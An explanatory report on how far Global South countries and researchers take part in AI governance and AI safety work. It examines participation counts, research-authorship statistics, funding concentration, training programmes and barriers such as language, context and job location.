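# Engaging the Global South in AI governance: regional gaps, barriers to participation and outreach programmes

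## What the Global South is, and what taking part in AI governance means

AI governance is the set of laws, standards, agreements and institutions that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. AI safety is a related field that aims to prevent harm from AI systems. Most of the courses, jobs and research posts in both fields are in North America and Europe, with a smaller number in a few Asian countries, although people use AI in many more places.

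India, for example, has more weekly users of OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, than any other country, the head of the company's Indian business told a newspaper (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Executive Says India Is ChatGPT's Largest Market by Weekly Users*, 2026). OpenAI (2026) had put the number above 100 million that February. But India's share of academic research on AI rules looks small. Of the 510 papers that *AI Governance in the Context of the EU AI Act* (2025) sorts by the kinds of AI system singled out in the European Union's AI law, 84 came from the United States, 76 from China, 40 from England and 12 from India. On bias in AI systems, *Whose fairness?* (2026) found 389 papers with an author in the United States and 25 with an author in India. Neither count includes work inside governments, companies or think tanks, so they are a rough guide.

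India is unusually large, but it isn't a freak case. The World Bank's *Strengthening AI Foundations* (2025) traced more than 40% of ChatGPT's traffic in mid-2025 to middle-income countries, with Brazil, India, Indonesia and Viet Nam in the lead. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimated that 27.5% of working-age people in the Global North and 15.4% in the Global South had used a generative AI product in early 2026, against 17.8% worldwide. Those three averages only fit together if about four in five working-age people live in the South, and in that case roughly seven in ten AI users live there too. Use per head is still much lower, and the gap is growing: it was 9.8 percentage points in the first half of 2025 and 12.1 by early 2026. (Microsoft works from usage data on its own products, with adjustments for things like internet access, so these are modelled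 estimates.)

### Who is in the Global South

The Global South is a loose term for most countries in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, Oceania and developing Asia. It has no agreed membership list, and authors differ on whether China belongs. Microsoft gives averages for the Global North and South without listing the countries in each group.

Some writers prefer "Global Majority", a name for roughly the same countries and peoples which stresses that they are most of the world's population. Its definition also varies, even between works by the same author. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) defines the term by history and race, as the countries of Africa, Asia, the Caribbean, Latin America and Oceania that have suffered socioeconomic marginalisation and whose people have come to be treated as ethnic minorities. This definition appears to include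 China. *A new writing series* (Okolo, 2025), a commentary for the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, instead defines the term by region, as Africa, the Caribbean, Latin America, the Middle East, Oceania (without Australia and New Zealand) and Central, South and Southeast Asia. This definition excludes China because it leaves out East Asia.

LMIC, short for low- and middle-income country, is the only one of the three labels with an official list. Every July, the World Bank sorts economies (218 in 2026) into four groups by gross national income per person, according to its *Who moves up and why?* (2026). LMICs are the economies in the lower three groups. Countries can change groups for reasons that have little to do with rising incomes. Jordan and Togo both moved up a group in 2026, though they remained LMICs. Jordan moved mainly because its statisticians found the economy to be nearly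 10% larger than they had thought, and Togo because a census cut the estimate of its population by 11.7%.

Some of the countries most active in AI fall under one label but not another. The income groups below come from *World Bank Data Country Classifications July 2026* (2026), a copy of the bank's list from ACPE, a US accreditor of pharmacy schools. The last column follows Okolo's list of regions.

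| | World Bank income group | LMIC? | Global Majority, by Okolo's regions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Upper-middle | Yes | No |
| Singapore | High | No | Yes |
| Chile | High | No | Yes |
| The six Gulf monarchies | High | No | Yes |
| Ukraine | Upper-middle | Yes | No |

The two labels differ on every row. Applicants from Shanghai and Kyiv would be eligible for a scholarship for citizens of LMICs, but an applicant from Santiago would not. If the scholarship were instead for the Global Majority, as defined by Okolo's list, only the applicant from Santiago would be eligible.

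Any count of the Global South depends most on whether it includes China. China produced about 36% of the world's AI publications in 2025, the United States 12% and India about 10%, according to *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025). China and India together therefore write nearly half of all AI papers, but if China is excluded from the South, India is the largest Southern contributor the paper singles out. The common complaint that the South is missing from AI research is plainly false if the South includes China, and at least arguable if it doesn't.

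Whether an event counts as a "first" can also depend on which countries the group includes. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) calls India's February 2026 summit the first in the international series on AI safety with a Global Majority host. South Korea hosted one in Seoul in May 2024, so the claim is true only if the Global Majority excludes South Korea.

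Singapore and the Gulf states have small populations, so they affect the totals less, but they show how widely AI use varies within the Global South. Microsoft ranks the United Arab Emirates first, with 70.1% of working-age people using AI, and Singapore second, with 63.4%. Both rates are about double the US rate of 31.3%. The same data put Nigeria at 10.1% and Kenya at 8.7%, as iAfrica reported. Income separates these countries better than hemisphere does. *Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?*, by Liu, Huang and Wang, estimates that 24% of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT in 2025, against 4.7% in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7% in low-income ones.

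### What counts as AI safety, and how people come to learn it

The definition of AI safety is also disputed. Okolo describes it as the research, strategies and policies meant to make AI systems reliable, keep them in line with human values and stop them from causing serious harm. This broad definition includes present problems such as biased decisions and unreliable software. In the narrower sense, AI safety means preventing severe harm from the most capable systems, such as loss of human control over them. Okolo objects that the leading institutions favour the narrow definition and so put abstract future scenarios ahead of harms that marginalised communities already face.

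*Whose Safety?* (2026) reports that over six years AI safety grew from 0.5% to 6.4% of accepted papers and overtook AI ethics, yet none of the 2,182 safety papers names Black or African-diaspora communities. A paper can help people it doesn't name, so this is better evidence about how much attention researchers pay to these communities than about whether the communities benefit from the research.

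The definition of AI safety also affects who is considered part of the field. A researcher in Lagos who tests a hiring tool for bias is working on AI safety under a broad definition but not a narrow one. A survey that uses the narrow definition will therefore find fewer safety researchers in Nigeria, regardless of how many people there work on AI.

Field-building is the work of recruiting, teaching and supporting people so that a research or policy field grows. In AI safety, it began on a small scale around a few universities, where students met in reading groups to discuss papers. Hardly any university taught the subject, so these groups often had no teacher and carried no credit. In 2021, organisers in Cambridge, England, turned a reading list of this kind, compiled by the researcher Richard Ngo, into an online course in which small groups met with facilitators by video call. This format,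 in which participants read the same material each week and discuss it at a fixed time, is called a cohort course and is now common. The Cambridge organisers later founded BlueDot Impact, which offers such courses free of charge. In principle, people no longer had to live near one of a few universities to join these discussions, though they still needed an internet connection, good English and a free evening.

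### Four ways of taking part

The easiest way into AI governance is as a learner, by taking a course, joining a reading group or attending workshops, though this is very different from writing the rules. Several organisations outside rich countries now cater to learners. Okolo names the ILINA Program and AI Safety Cape Town in Africa and AI Safety Colombia in Latin America.

A researcher produces new work, such as papers, tests of AI systems and policy analysis. This takes far more time than a course does, and it usually requires a salary or a grant.

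Advisers and officials work on the decisions of a government or a regional body. According to Okolo and Raji, dozens of African experts contributed to the African Union's continental AI strategy of July 2024. In December 2024, Nigeria's House of Representatives passed four AI bills at second reading. Such texts need people to draft them, comment on them and later enforce them. AI Safety Asia, another of the groups that Okolo describes, trains civil servants for this work.

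The last way is open only to states. A state with a seat sends delegates to summits, treaty talks and the bodies that write technical standards, and can object to a text before it is final. Many states have no seat. In 2024, a UN advisory body counted 118 countries that belonged to none of seven leading AI governance initiatives.

Having more learners may sometimes lead in time to more researchers, better officials and a stronger voice abroad, but each step also depends on something that the step before doesn't supply.

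A lack of jobs is usually what stops people who have studied AI from going on to do research. Okolo and Raji cite an estimate that 42% of top-tier AI research talent moves abroad, and point to the higher salaries and better resources at large companies in richer countries. A graduate who finishes a course in Accra and then takes a research post in London adds to Britain's research workforce rather than Ghana's. The graduate may well keep working on Ghanaian questions, or return later with better training. If a programme reports only how many people completed its course, its funders can't tell which of these things happened.

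Strength in AI research doesn't guarantee strength in governance research either, because a country can train many machine-learning engineers without anyone paying them to study regulation. Researchers in India write about a tenth of the world's AI publications but only 12 of the 510 governance papers counted above, or about 2%. The two samples differ, so the exact ratio means little, but the drop is large.

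A seat for the state also does little by itself for the people who live there. India launched an AI safety institute (a government body that tests advanced AI systems or studies their risks) in January 2025 and hosted the summit a year later. Both steps raised India's standing, but a government can decide to take them while its universities have few posts in the subject. In Africa, strategies have advanced faster than staffing. The African Union has 55 members and a continental strategy, but *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) found concrete activity on safety, accuracy or reliability in only 26.8% of the states it measured, and no dedicated AI safety institute anywhere on the continent.

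Progress in a region can also be concentrated in one country. Singapore has issued 25 AI governance initiatives by Okolo's count, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) places it among the world leaders in AI researchers per person. Okolo finds that Singapore's neighbours Brunei, Laos, Myanmar and East Timor are still not part of discussions on AI safety. A programme that reports good results in Southeast Asia may therefore have reached mostly Singaporeans.

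Officials may also end up applying rules that their country had no part in writing. The usual example is the Brussels effect, in which firms and governments outside the EU adopt its rules. Okolo and Raji argue that this pushes Global Majority countries towards frameworks that often overlook their priorities. Local officials and advisers can still copy, change or reject the EU text without taking part in EU lawmaking. Nigeria's main AI bill, for instance, provides for risk assessment but leaves out the four risk levels of the EU's AI Act.

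### Non-EU communities in European programmes

Groups from outside Europe often join European programmes and networks for people who work on AI. "Non-EU AI communities" are groups outside the European Union that take part in programmes, networks or policy processes organised around Europe. A student group in Nairobi or Bogotá is one if it signs up for an event of the European Network for AI Safety, which links AI safety groups across the continent. So is a Brazilian association that comments on an EU rule because its members sell software to European customers.

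The term "non-EU" refers only to membership of the European Union, so it includes wealthy places at the centre of the field, such as London and San Francisco. An organiser who reports many "non-EU participants" may mean people from Britain, Switzerland and the United States, who face few of the difficulties that someone in Kampala does. Readers can't tell how many participants came from the Global South unless the organiser breaks the figure down by country.

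### Language, context and availability

What keeps people out falls under three broad headings, and many would-be participants run into all of them at once.

Language is the most visible barrier. Courses and meetings are mostly in English, and so is much of the testing of AI systems. *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (2026) describes developers who design safety filters in English for people who write in low-resource languages (those with little digital text or speech for training and testing AI) or mix Hindi and English in one sentence.

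Context is how well the material fits the place where it will be used. A course in perfect Swahili can still fit poorly if it teaches American court cases and European law to someone who will advise the government of Tanzania.

Availability is whether a person can attend, given working hours, time zones, money, visas and internet access. Okolo and Raji report that 37% of people in Africa use the internet, compared with 67% worldwide, so even a free online course is out of reach for most people there.

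## How large the regional gap is and how it is measured

Most attempts to measure the gap count either the states that have joined international AI agreements or the places where authors of research papers work. Both methods show a wide gap, but its size depends a lot on which agreements and papers are counted.

### The UN's count of states

The best-known figure comes from the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). The body, a group of experts formed in October 2023, picked seven international AI initiatives from outside the UN and checked which of the 193 UN member states were party to each:

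- the AI principles of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries (2019)
- the AI principles of the G20, a group of large economies (2019)
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–2024)
- the ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI (2022)
- the G7 ministers' statement (2023)
- the Bletchley Declaration, from the first AI safety summit (2023)
- the Seoul ministerial declaration, from the second summit (2024)

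Seven states were party to all of these and 118 to none.

The figure of seven is almost a direct result of the choice of initiatives. Only the G7 members (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) could be party to a G7 statement, so no more than seven states could be party to all seven initiatives. The G7 members also all belong to the OECD and the G20, so membership alone gave each of them three of the seven items. Two other states were party to six initiatives, and the one they lacked must have been the G7 statement. Without that item, nine states would have been party to every initiative.

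The count of 118 countries that are party to none of the sampled initiatives would be the same without the G7 statement, because every G7 member is party to at least one other. Including the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, has more effect and helps explain why hardly any European state is party to none.

| UN regional group | States | Party to none of the seven | Share |
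|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others (including the US, Canada and Australia) | 29 | 0 | 0% |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 | 4% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 | 76% |
| Asia-Pacific | 54 | 44 | 81% |
| Africa | 54 | 48 | 89% |

This measure counts Andorra and San Marino as participants but not Bangladesh. It also counts a state that spent two years negotiating a treaty the same as one that signed a summit declaration.

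In Latin America, ties to the OECD explain which countries take part in AI governance initiatives. Okolo and Raji name eight countries in the region that belong to the OECD or adhere to its AI principles: Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay. The UN body also found eight states in the region that were party to at least one initiative, so these must be the same eight, none of which is a Caribbean island.

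The count leaves out three texts adopted by institutions in which nearly every state has a seat: the 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI from UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, which has 194 member states, and two resolutions on AI that the UN General Assembly adopted in 2024. Including any of them would have reduced the 118 to almost zero. The omission is defensible, because supporting a text that nearly every government backs is weak evidence of a state's influence. But it also suited the report's argument, since the report recommends a UN policy dialogue, a UN scientific panel and an AI office in the UN Secretariat.

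The sample also excludes regional agreements. In April 2025, 49 of the African Union's 55 members endorsed an Africa Declaration on AI, but none would get credit for it under the body's rules. The sample does include the Council of Europe's drafting group, presumably because countries from other regions took part.

The 118 states that are party to none of the initiatives make up 61% of the 193 states, but a smaller share of the world's population. China, India, Indonesia and Brazil all belong to the G20, so most of the world's largest populations live in states that are party to at least one initiative.

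In late 2025, the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) still repeated the figures of 7 and 118. The conference is a Chinese-led organisation that also wants the UN at the centre of AI governance. The report's wording suggests that only seven countries took part in the seven initiatives, but 75 took part in at least one. An up-to-date count would need to account for the Paris summit statement of February 2025, published with its signatories by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), and perhaps the UN's new Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Adding initiatives can only lower the number of states that belong to none, so 118 is probably too high now.

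### An index of 40 countries

The *Global Index for AI Safety* (2025), produced by Yi Zeng's research groups in Beijing, covers far fewer countries (40) but scores them on more than signatures, including their laws, institutions, research and international activity. One of its tables shows that six governments took part in all five of the international efforts it lists: France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. None of the six is an LMIC, and only Singapore is on Okolo's list of Global Majority regions.

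The World Internet Conference describes these six as having signed all five declarations, but only four of the items are documents: the Bletchley and Seoul texts, and two statements on military AI from a separate series of summits. The fifth is the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, in 2024, where most participants already had such an institute. If only the documents count, eight countries signed them all, including Germany and the Netherlands.

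The choice of countries is a bigger weakness. South Africa is the only African country in the index, although the UN body found six African states that were party to at least one of its initiatives. Kenya isn't among the 40 countries, even though it belongs to the network of safety institutes. The index therefore can't measure how far Africa is behind.

Chile, India, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia signed both the Bletchley and Seoul summit texts, while Denmark, Norway and Sweden signed neither, so the signatories don't divide neatly between North and South. Invitations to those summits seem to have depended on more than wealth.

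The overall scores have a similar pattern. They fall steeply after the twelfth country, from 40.2 out of 100 for the Netherlands to 27.9 for Argentina, and below that point rich and poorer countries are mixed. South Africa (24.9) scores higher than Norway (22.8) and Denmark (19.1). The index's conclusion that developed countries are generally better prepared fits the top twelve, where China is the only LMIC, much better than it fits the other 28.

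Some of the scoring is also generous. Argentina gets credit for a national AI safety institution based on a government unit announced among new tools against cybercrime. India gets no credit, although it launched its AI safety institute the month before the index came out.

### Drafting a treaty and signing it

The Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law is the first legally binding international treaty on AI. Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay took part in the negotiations, but Okolo and Raji found that no Global Majority country had signed it by July 2025.

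That changed on 2 September 2025, when Uruguay signed, according to the entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* in the Dutch government's treaty database. The other four Latin American countries that helped draft the treaty were still not listed there in October 2026.

Albania's signature in June 2026 brought the total to 21 (Council of Europe, 2026), made up of 20 states and the EU. Fifteen of the states are members of the Council of Europe, and the other five are Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. No EU country signed separately, so counting the EU's signature as covering its 27 members raises the number of states from 20 to 47. On either count, Uruguay is the only state from Latin America and there are none from Africa.

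How inclusive the treaty looks also depends on the label used. It looks fairly inclusive by income, because Ukraine, Moldova and several countries in the Balkans and the Caucasus have signed. But Uruguay is the only signatory from the Global Majority, and it is a high-income country.

Missing signatures are weaker evidence of exclusion than the UN count. The four Latin American drafters took part in the negotiations and, like other states outside the Council of Europe, can sign, so they may well have chosen not to. Not signing also makes little legal difference for now. A state normally becomes bound by a treaty of this kind when it ratifies, and the Dutch government's treaty database lists only one ratification, by the EU in May 2026.

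### Where the authors work

Research is easier to count than influence because papers usually state where their authors work. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, made one of the first large counts for AI safety. It trained a machine-learning model to identify safety papers in an academic database, using a very broad definition of safety. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* covers about 30,000 articles from 2017 to 2022. Of these, 40% had American authors, 19% European and 12% Chinese. Among the most-cited tenth, 58% had American authors.

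The United States had a much larger share of safety research than of AI research in general. ETO's *The state of global AI research* found that, over the same years, 18% of all AI articles had American authors, 17% had European authors and 25% had Chinese authors. Europe's share was about the same in both, while the United States was ahead of China only in safety research.

These figures are out of date, and a later version suggests they were never very precise. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* moves the period forward by one year, to 2018–2023, and covers about 45,000 articles. The American share is 30%, the European 18% and the Chinese 12%.

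The fall in the American share from 40% to 30% is much more likely to come from a change in the data or in how the model sorted articles than from a real decline. The two periods share five of their six years, so for the share to drop that far just by replacing 2017 with 2023, Americans would need to have worked on only about 10% to 15% of the safety articles published in 2023. ETO calls its numbers fuzzy estimates. Neither of its two reports on safety gives a figure for Africa, Latin America or South Asia.

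The *Global Index for AI Safety* found about 33,000 safety papers from its 40 countries by searching DBLP, a bibliography of computer science, using keywords and the Chinese language model DeepSeek-R1. China had 28.8% of them and the United States 28.1%. India had 784, only slightly more than Singapore's 745.

China's share is 12% or 29%, depending on which count is used. The two counts use different databases and different definitions, and the index includes a large body of work on privacy and data security. The index also leaves out papers from countries outside its 40, which inflates the shares of those it covers.

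*Whose fairness?* provides a third count, covering research on bias in AI systems. A team based mainly in Nepal searched five academic databases and the proceedings of a leading fairness conference, followed up citations, and screened the results by hand. This left 692 papers, nearly all from 2015 or later, of which 48.7% had a first author in the United States. The first author has usually led the work, so this is a better guide to who sets the agenda than a count that credits every country on a paper.

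The American share was even higher, at 58.3%, in general work on fairness, which supplies definitions and tests for researchers in areas such as medicine and hiring. The team worries that methods developed in so few places may fail elsewhere, but says its data don't directly show this.

These counts, together with the governance papers from the previous section, give the following shares:

| Count | Subject | Papers | US | China | India |
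|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETO, 2017–2022 | AI safety, broadly defined | about 30,000 | 40% | 12% | not given |
| ETO, 2018–2023 | AI safety, broadly defined | about 45,000 | 30% | 12% | not given |
| Global Index for AI Safety | AI safety, including privacy | about 33,000 | 28.1% | 28.8% | 2.4% |
| Whose fairness? (first authors) | Bias in AI | 692 | 48.7% | 7.4% | 2.9% |
| AI Governance in the Context of the EU AI Act | AI governance | 510 | 16.5% | 14.9% | 2.4% |

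Estimates of the American and Chinese shares vary so much that no single figure is worth quoting without its source. India's share is probably the most solid result in the table, because three teams using different databases and definitions each put it between 2% and 3%. India's share of all AI publications is much higher, at a tenth.

All of these counts are based on where authors work, not where they come from. They therefore measure where the jobs are and can't show how many people from the Global South work in the field.

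### Whose problems the papers cover

Where a paper comes from does not show which places or people it studies, so the subject of research needs its own measure. *Whose Safety?* examined 69,290 papers that ten major AI conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025 and found that no safety paper named Black or African-diaspora communities. A language model used each paper's title and abstract to classify its topic and record any communities named. A second model repeated the work on a sample, and one of the researchers checked the cases where the two disagreed.

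Only 11% of the AI safety abstracts mention harm to any people or social groups, compared with 78% of the AI ethics abstracts. The lack of references to Black communities is therefore part of a broader habit of writing about models and leaving out the people who use them. The researchers see that habit as the problem because it means people in the field can claim to protect everyone without checking who is at risk.

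The study measures race, which is a poor substitute for region. It would count a paper on Black Americans but not one on farmers in Bangladesh. Its closest measure of region is a category for work on the Global South and decolonial perspectives, which contains 42 of the 4,226 ethics papers, or 1%. The list of safety topics has no such category, so the study doesn't show how many safety papers deal with the Global South. It also covers only titles and abstracts, and leaves out journals, workshops and preprints (papers posted online before peer review), where researchers without the money to travel to a big conference may be more likely to publish.

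### What English-language databases miss

ETO's research database covers only work in English, partly because Chinese policies have made Chinese-language publication data hard to obtain. *Whose fairness?* also relies on databases of mainly English-language sources, indexed by companies and societies in the Global North. A Brazilian law journal in Portuguese or a Senegalese ministry's report in French is unlikely to appear in any of these counts.

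The omissions lower the South's share by an amount that varies by country. China's true share could be much higher than the one counted. ETO's first count found about 3,600 articles with Chinese authors (12% of 30,000) and roughly 12,000 with American authors. China would match the United States if ETO had missed a little over two Chinese-language articles for each Chinese article it found, which is quite possible because China has so many journals of its own.

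The same allowance for missed papers makes much less difference for India, where researchers publish mostly in English. If the databases behind *Whose fairness?* had missed two Indian papers for every one they included, India's total would rise from 25 to 75, still less than a fifth of the American total. The team expects that wider coverage would change the size of the imbalance but not its direction, and for India this seems right. This is harder to judge for Latin America and French-speaking Africa, where much more of the relevant work may be in languages other than English.

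Databases can also miss work in English, because many local journals aren't in the large indexes. Governance research is probably undercounted more than technical research, since so much of it appears as reports and legal advice.

### Counting people

Counting researchers would be more informative about the field than counting papers. Among these studies, *Whose fairness?* comes closest to doing this. It found 1,145 people in the United States who had written on AI bias, 241 in China, 183 in the UK and 64 in India. The team matched authors by name, so two people with the same name count as one. The figures cover one topic over about eleven years, and many of the people counted probably wrote a single paper and moved on.

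None of these studies counts course applicants, participants or staff by country. Paper counts can't replace those figures, because a course may train hundreds of people who never publish, and many jobs in AI governance involve advising or drafting rather than research.

Organisers could fill much of this gap in the data from their own records if they published, for each country, how many people applied, got a place, finished and later found work in the field. A drop at each stage would suggest a different problem. If hardly anyone in Ghana applies, the course may be unknown there. If many apply but few get in, the selection criteria need review. If many finish but none find work in the field, more courses won't help much.

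## How funding, jobs and personal networks keep the field in a few places

AI safety stays concentrated in a few places partly because funding, training and hiring there reinforce one another. Funders find people through their own searches and contacts, and training programmes run where mentors and employers already are. Graduates take jobs with those employers, and some later select and recommend the next trainees. This cycle can leave out applicants from Accra or Lima even if nobody intends to exclude them. Okolo and Raji describe a similar cycle in AI as a whole, where the leading companies attract more talent, then more money, and so extend their lead.

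It's easy to check where programmes and jobs are, but much harder to show that funders prefer people they know, or that they would choose differently if they searched more widely.

### How funders find people

A few funders provide most of the money. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, a website where donors back public proposals, gives estimates for 13 funders that add up to about $1.85 billion for 2026. More than half comes from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a US organisation that mainly distributes the money of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. The funders that Manifund marks as open to general applications account for only about $142 million, or 8%. These totals are rough because Manifund double-counts money that some funders give through each other.

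Most of the other large funders choose whom to approach. Macroscopic, a Swiss funder, doesn't reply to most proposals, and the Astralis Foundation in the UK doesn't take unsolicited requests. Coefficient usually finds grants through its own research, but it is less closed than the 8% suggests because it also has an open call for training programmes, events and local groups, the kinds of work a new group in Kampala would be likely to propose.

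Coefficient has recently become less open in some areas. Luke Muehlhauser's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) explains that Coefficient closed one open call so that its staff could spend more time designing new projects and recruiting founders for them. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) singles out staff at the leading AI companies as likely founders, few of whom live in LMICs. Relying on references also puts applicants at a disadvantage if the funder doesn't know their former colleagues. *What’s wrong with grantmaking* lists how strongly former colleagues endorse an applicant as one of the questions to ask.

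This evidence does not prove that funders favour people they know. Muehlhauser reports that much of Coefficient's success with new organisations has come from founders outside its immediate networks, though those founders may still have lived in California. Without acceptance rates by country, the claim that funders pass over equally good applicants from further away remains unproven.

Some newer funding is easier to get. Astralis focuses partly on Asia and has funded the Singapore AI Safety Hub. The Berlin-based GTR AI Safety Fund opened in September 2026 with no geographic focus. BlueDot Impact, the course provider, had made 1,276 grants by November 2026, nearly all that year, averaging about $7,200. Applying for its smallest grants takes about 15 minutes, and decisions take five days. This should help people without contacts, although the total doesn't show how many recipients live outside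 rich countries.

### Why training and jobs cluster

BlueDot's own history shows how strongly the hubs attract organisations. It started in Cambridge, moved to London in 2023 and moved its headquarters to San Francisco in 2026, according to BlueDot Impact. It is now building a campus there for more than 200 people. The British government's AI safety institute (UK AISI) has also opened an office in the city, and its *Announcing our San Francisco office* gives hiring as one of the reasons.

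Programmes seem to locate near mentors and employers more than near funders. MATS, a fellowship that pairs trainees with experienced researchers, runs in Berkeley, London or remotely, depending on each mentor's preference. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* lists mentors from organisations including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the UK institute, so fellows spend three months working for people who may soon be hiring.

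The jobs are in much the same places. *Alignment-related jobs outside of London/SF* gives an older count from the job board of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. Of 112 roles in AI safety and policy, 61 were in San Francisco and 16 in London, together 69% of the total. In 2026, 80,000 Hours listed 28 roles at OpenAI on the US West Coast and 28 at Google DeepMind in the UK. It marks both companies as offering visa sponsorship, although visa refusals still stop some people.

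Governance jobs can be even harder to get from outside. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of writing on hiring in the field, finds that work on US policy usually requires living in or near Washington, and work on EU policy requires living in Brussels. Some government posts also require citizenship or a security clearance, which a Kenyan graduate cannot get by taking a course.

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 1,100 people worked full-time in AI safety in 2025 and lists their employers. None of the listed organisations appears to be based in Africa, Latin America or South Asia. The Chinese organisations employ about 45 people, or 4% of the total.

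But the list leaves out groups such as the ILINA Program in Africa and the Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub, and a researcher at a listed centre in Berkeley pointed out that many Chinese groups are missing. The list began as an online search, with help from an AI research tool, so it partly reflects which groups are easy to find. *The AI safety conversation is missing 1.4 billion people* similarly argues that African groups are doing work that the wider field rarely sees. Funders who rely on their own searches could easily miss the same groups.

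### How graduates become mentors and referees

Most people in the field seem to have entered it through other people. Asya Bergal's *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026) describes a 2023 Coefficient survey of 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks or were likely to. Respondents named the four main influences on their careers. A quarter named a university group, and only 2% named the online AI safety course that grew into BlueDot's, though the course was quite new at the time. Coefficient found some respondents through the programmes it was asking about, so the survey probably overstates the influence of those programmes.

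Bergal also collected career stories, including some about people who benefited from the field's programmes and contacts and now provide mentors or grants themselves. Marius Hobbhahn took part in MATS in 2023, met early colleagues there and founded Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception and now supplies mentors to MATS. Max Nadeau went to a three-day retreat in the San Francisco Bay Area, stayed for six weeks, got an internship through someone he met there, and now makes grants at Coefficient. Bergal chose these cases to illustrate a point, so they show that this can happen but not how often it does.

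Ryan Kidd's story shows how someone far from the field's hubs can enter it by travelling to one. He was a physics student in Queensland when he went to a workshop in Berkeley, where he met funders and leading researchers. He now directs MATS.

In a 2025 survey answered by 123 MATS graduates, 32 credited the programme with better research or technical skills, 30 with a stronger CV, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a reference from their mentor (MATS, 2026). MATS concludes that connections and credentials matter most, but this holds only when the last three answers are added together, since skills were the most common single answer. The survey was voluntary, and successful graduates were probably more likely to reply.

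Earlier access to the field also helps people get into MATS. For its experimental research track in summer 2026, MATS gave each applicant a combined score in which research skills counted for half. It multiplied the research score by 0.6 if the applicant's experience was distant from the projects on offer. An applicant with 80 points on every measure would score 80 overall with directly relevant experience, but 64 with distant experience. The rule is reasonable for a 12-week programme that needs people to start quickly, but it disadvantages applicants from countries where no laboratory does this kind of work.

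Insiders can use the same connections to bring in new people. Black in AI Safety and Ethics (BASE) began in late 2025 to train Black researchers, including people in Africa. Two of its three founders had managed research at MATS, and Kidd sits on BASE's advisory board. Kidd also has a budget to allocate through Manifund, where BASE was raising money.

### What the FTX collapse did to distant projects

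In 2023 Renan Araújo, a Brazilian organiser, divided the recent history of field-building in low- and middle-income countries into three phases. His personal account drew on his work on Condor Camp, a programme for students in Brazil, and on conversations with dozens of organisers in other countries.

Araújo's growth phase lasted until November 2022. Funders readily paid for experiments, and many of the first projects in LMICs began as such experiments. Generalists from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, often ran them. They tended to present AI as one of several threats to future generations, which was hard to argue in countries with more immediate problems. But few people there had strong opinions about AI safety yet, so a clumsy introduction seemed to do little harm.

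The crisis phase began that month with the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a major donor to effective altruism. FTX's money was lost, and other funders became slower and more cautious. Accusations of racism and sexual harassment against prominent people in the movement came out in the same months.

Araújo thought that projects in low- and middle-income countries suffered most. Funders saw many of them as experiments, which were the easiest projects to cut. Organisers in these countries were more likely to be helping to pay their family's bills and could not wait months for a decision, so some had already moved on when the money came back. There was also no established local field to offset the bad news. Araújo heard of professors and other experts in Brazil, India and Mexico who warned newcomers that AI safety lacked rigour and resembled a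 doomsday cult. Unlike a student in Oxford, a student in Recife probably couldn't compare such a warning with researchers they had met. These explanations are plausible, but Araújo had no figures on closures, so it isn't clear how much worse these projects did than new ones in rich countries.

The mainstream phase started in March 2023. ChatGPT and a widely reported open letter on the dangers of AI had made the subject much easier to raise, and grants slowly returned for projects that could meet a higher standard. Organisers now had to compete with many other groups for the attention of officials and journalists.

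Coefficient's commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. *Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety* (2026) estimates that Coefficient has given the region roughly $800,000 in total for such work, less than a quarter of 1% of what it committed worldwide in 2025 alone.

Two of the region's best-known programmes, Condor Camp and the AI Futures Fellowship in Mexico City, have closed. Meanwhile, the Buenos Aires hub has grown to about 200 members. It offers courses, weekly workshops and a six-month paid scholarship, and its members publish research. Funding may not fully explain these differences, since an organiser in Bogotá saw organisers' time as the main constraint.

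The groups that remain depend heavily on foreign donors. *Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety* finds that the main science councils in Brazil, Argentina, Chile and Mexico fund AI research but have no identifiable budget for safety. According to Manifund, the Long-Term Future Fund, one of the main sources of small grants, made between 100 and 200 grants a year until 2024, made 20 in 2025 and closed in August 2026. Individuals can still apply to a successor fund and to BlueDot, which has taken over Coefficient's grants for people changing careers.

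New groups also continue to form. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) reports on one that started at India's AI summit in February.

### When trained people leave

Training can weaken a local field by helping its best members leave. If a student trained by a group in São Paulo takes a job in London, the group loses the person best able to teach its next students, and those students will have to look abroad for mentors.

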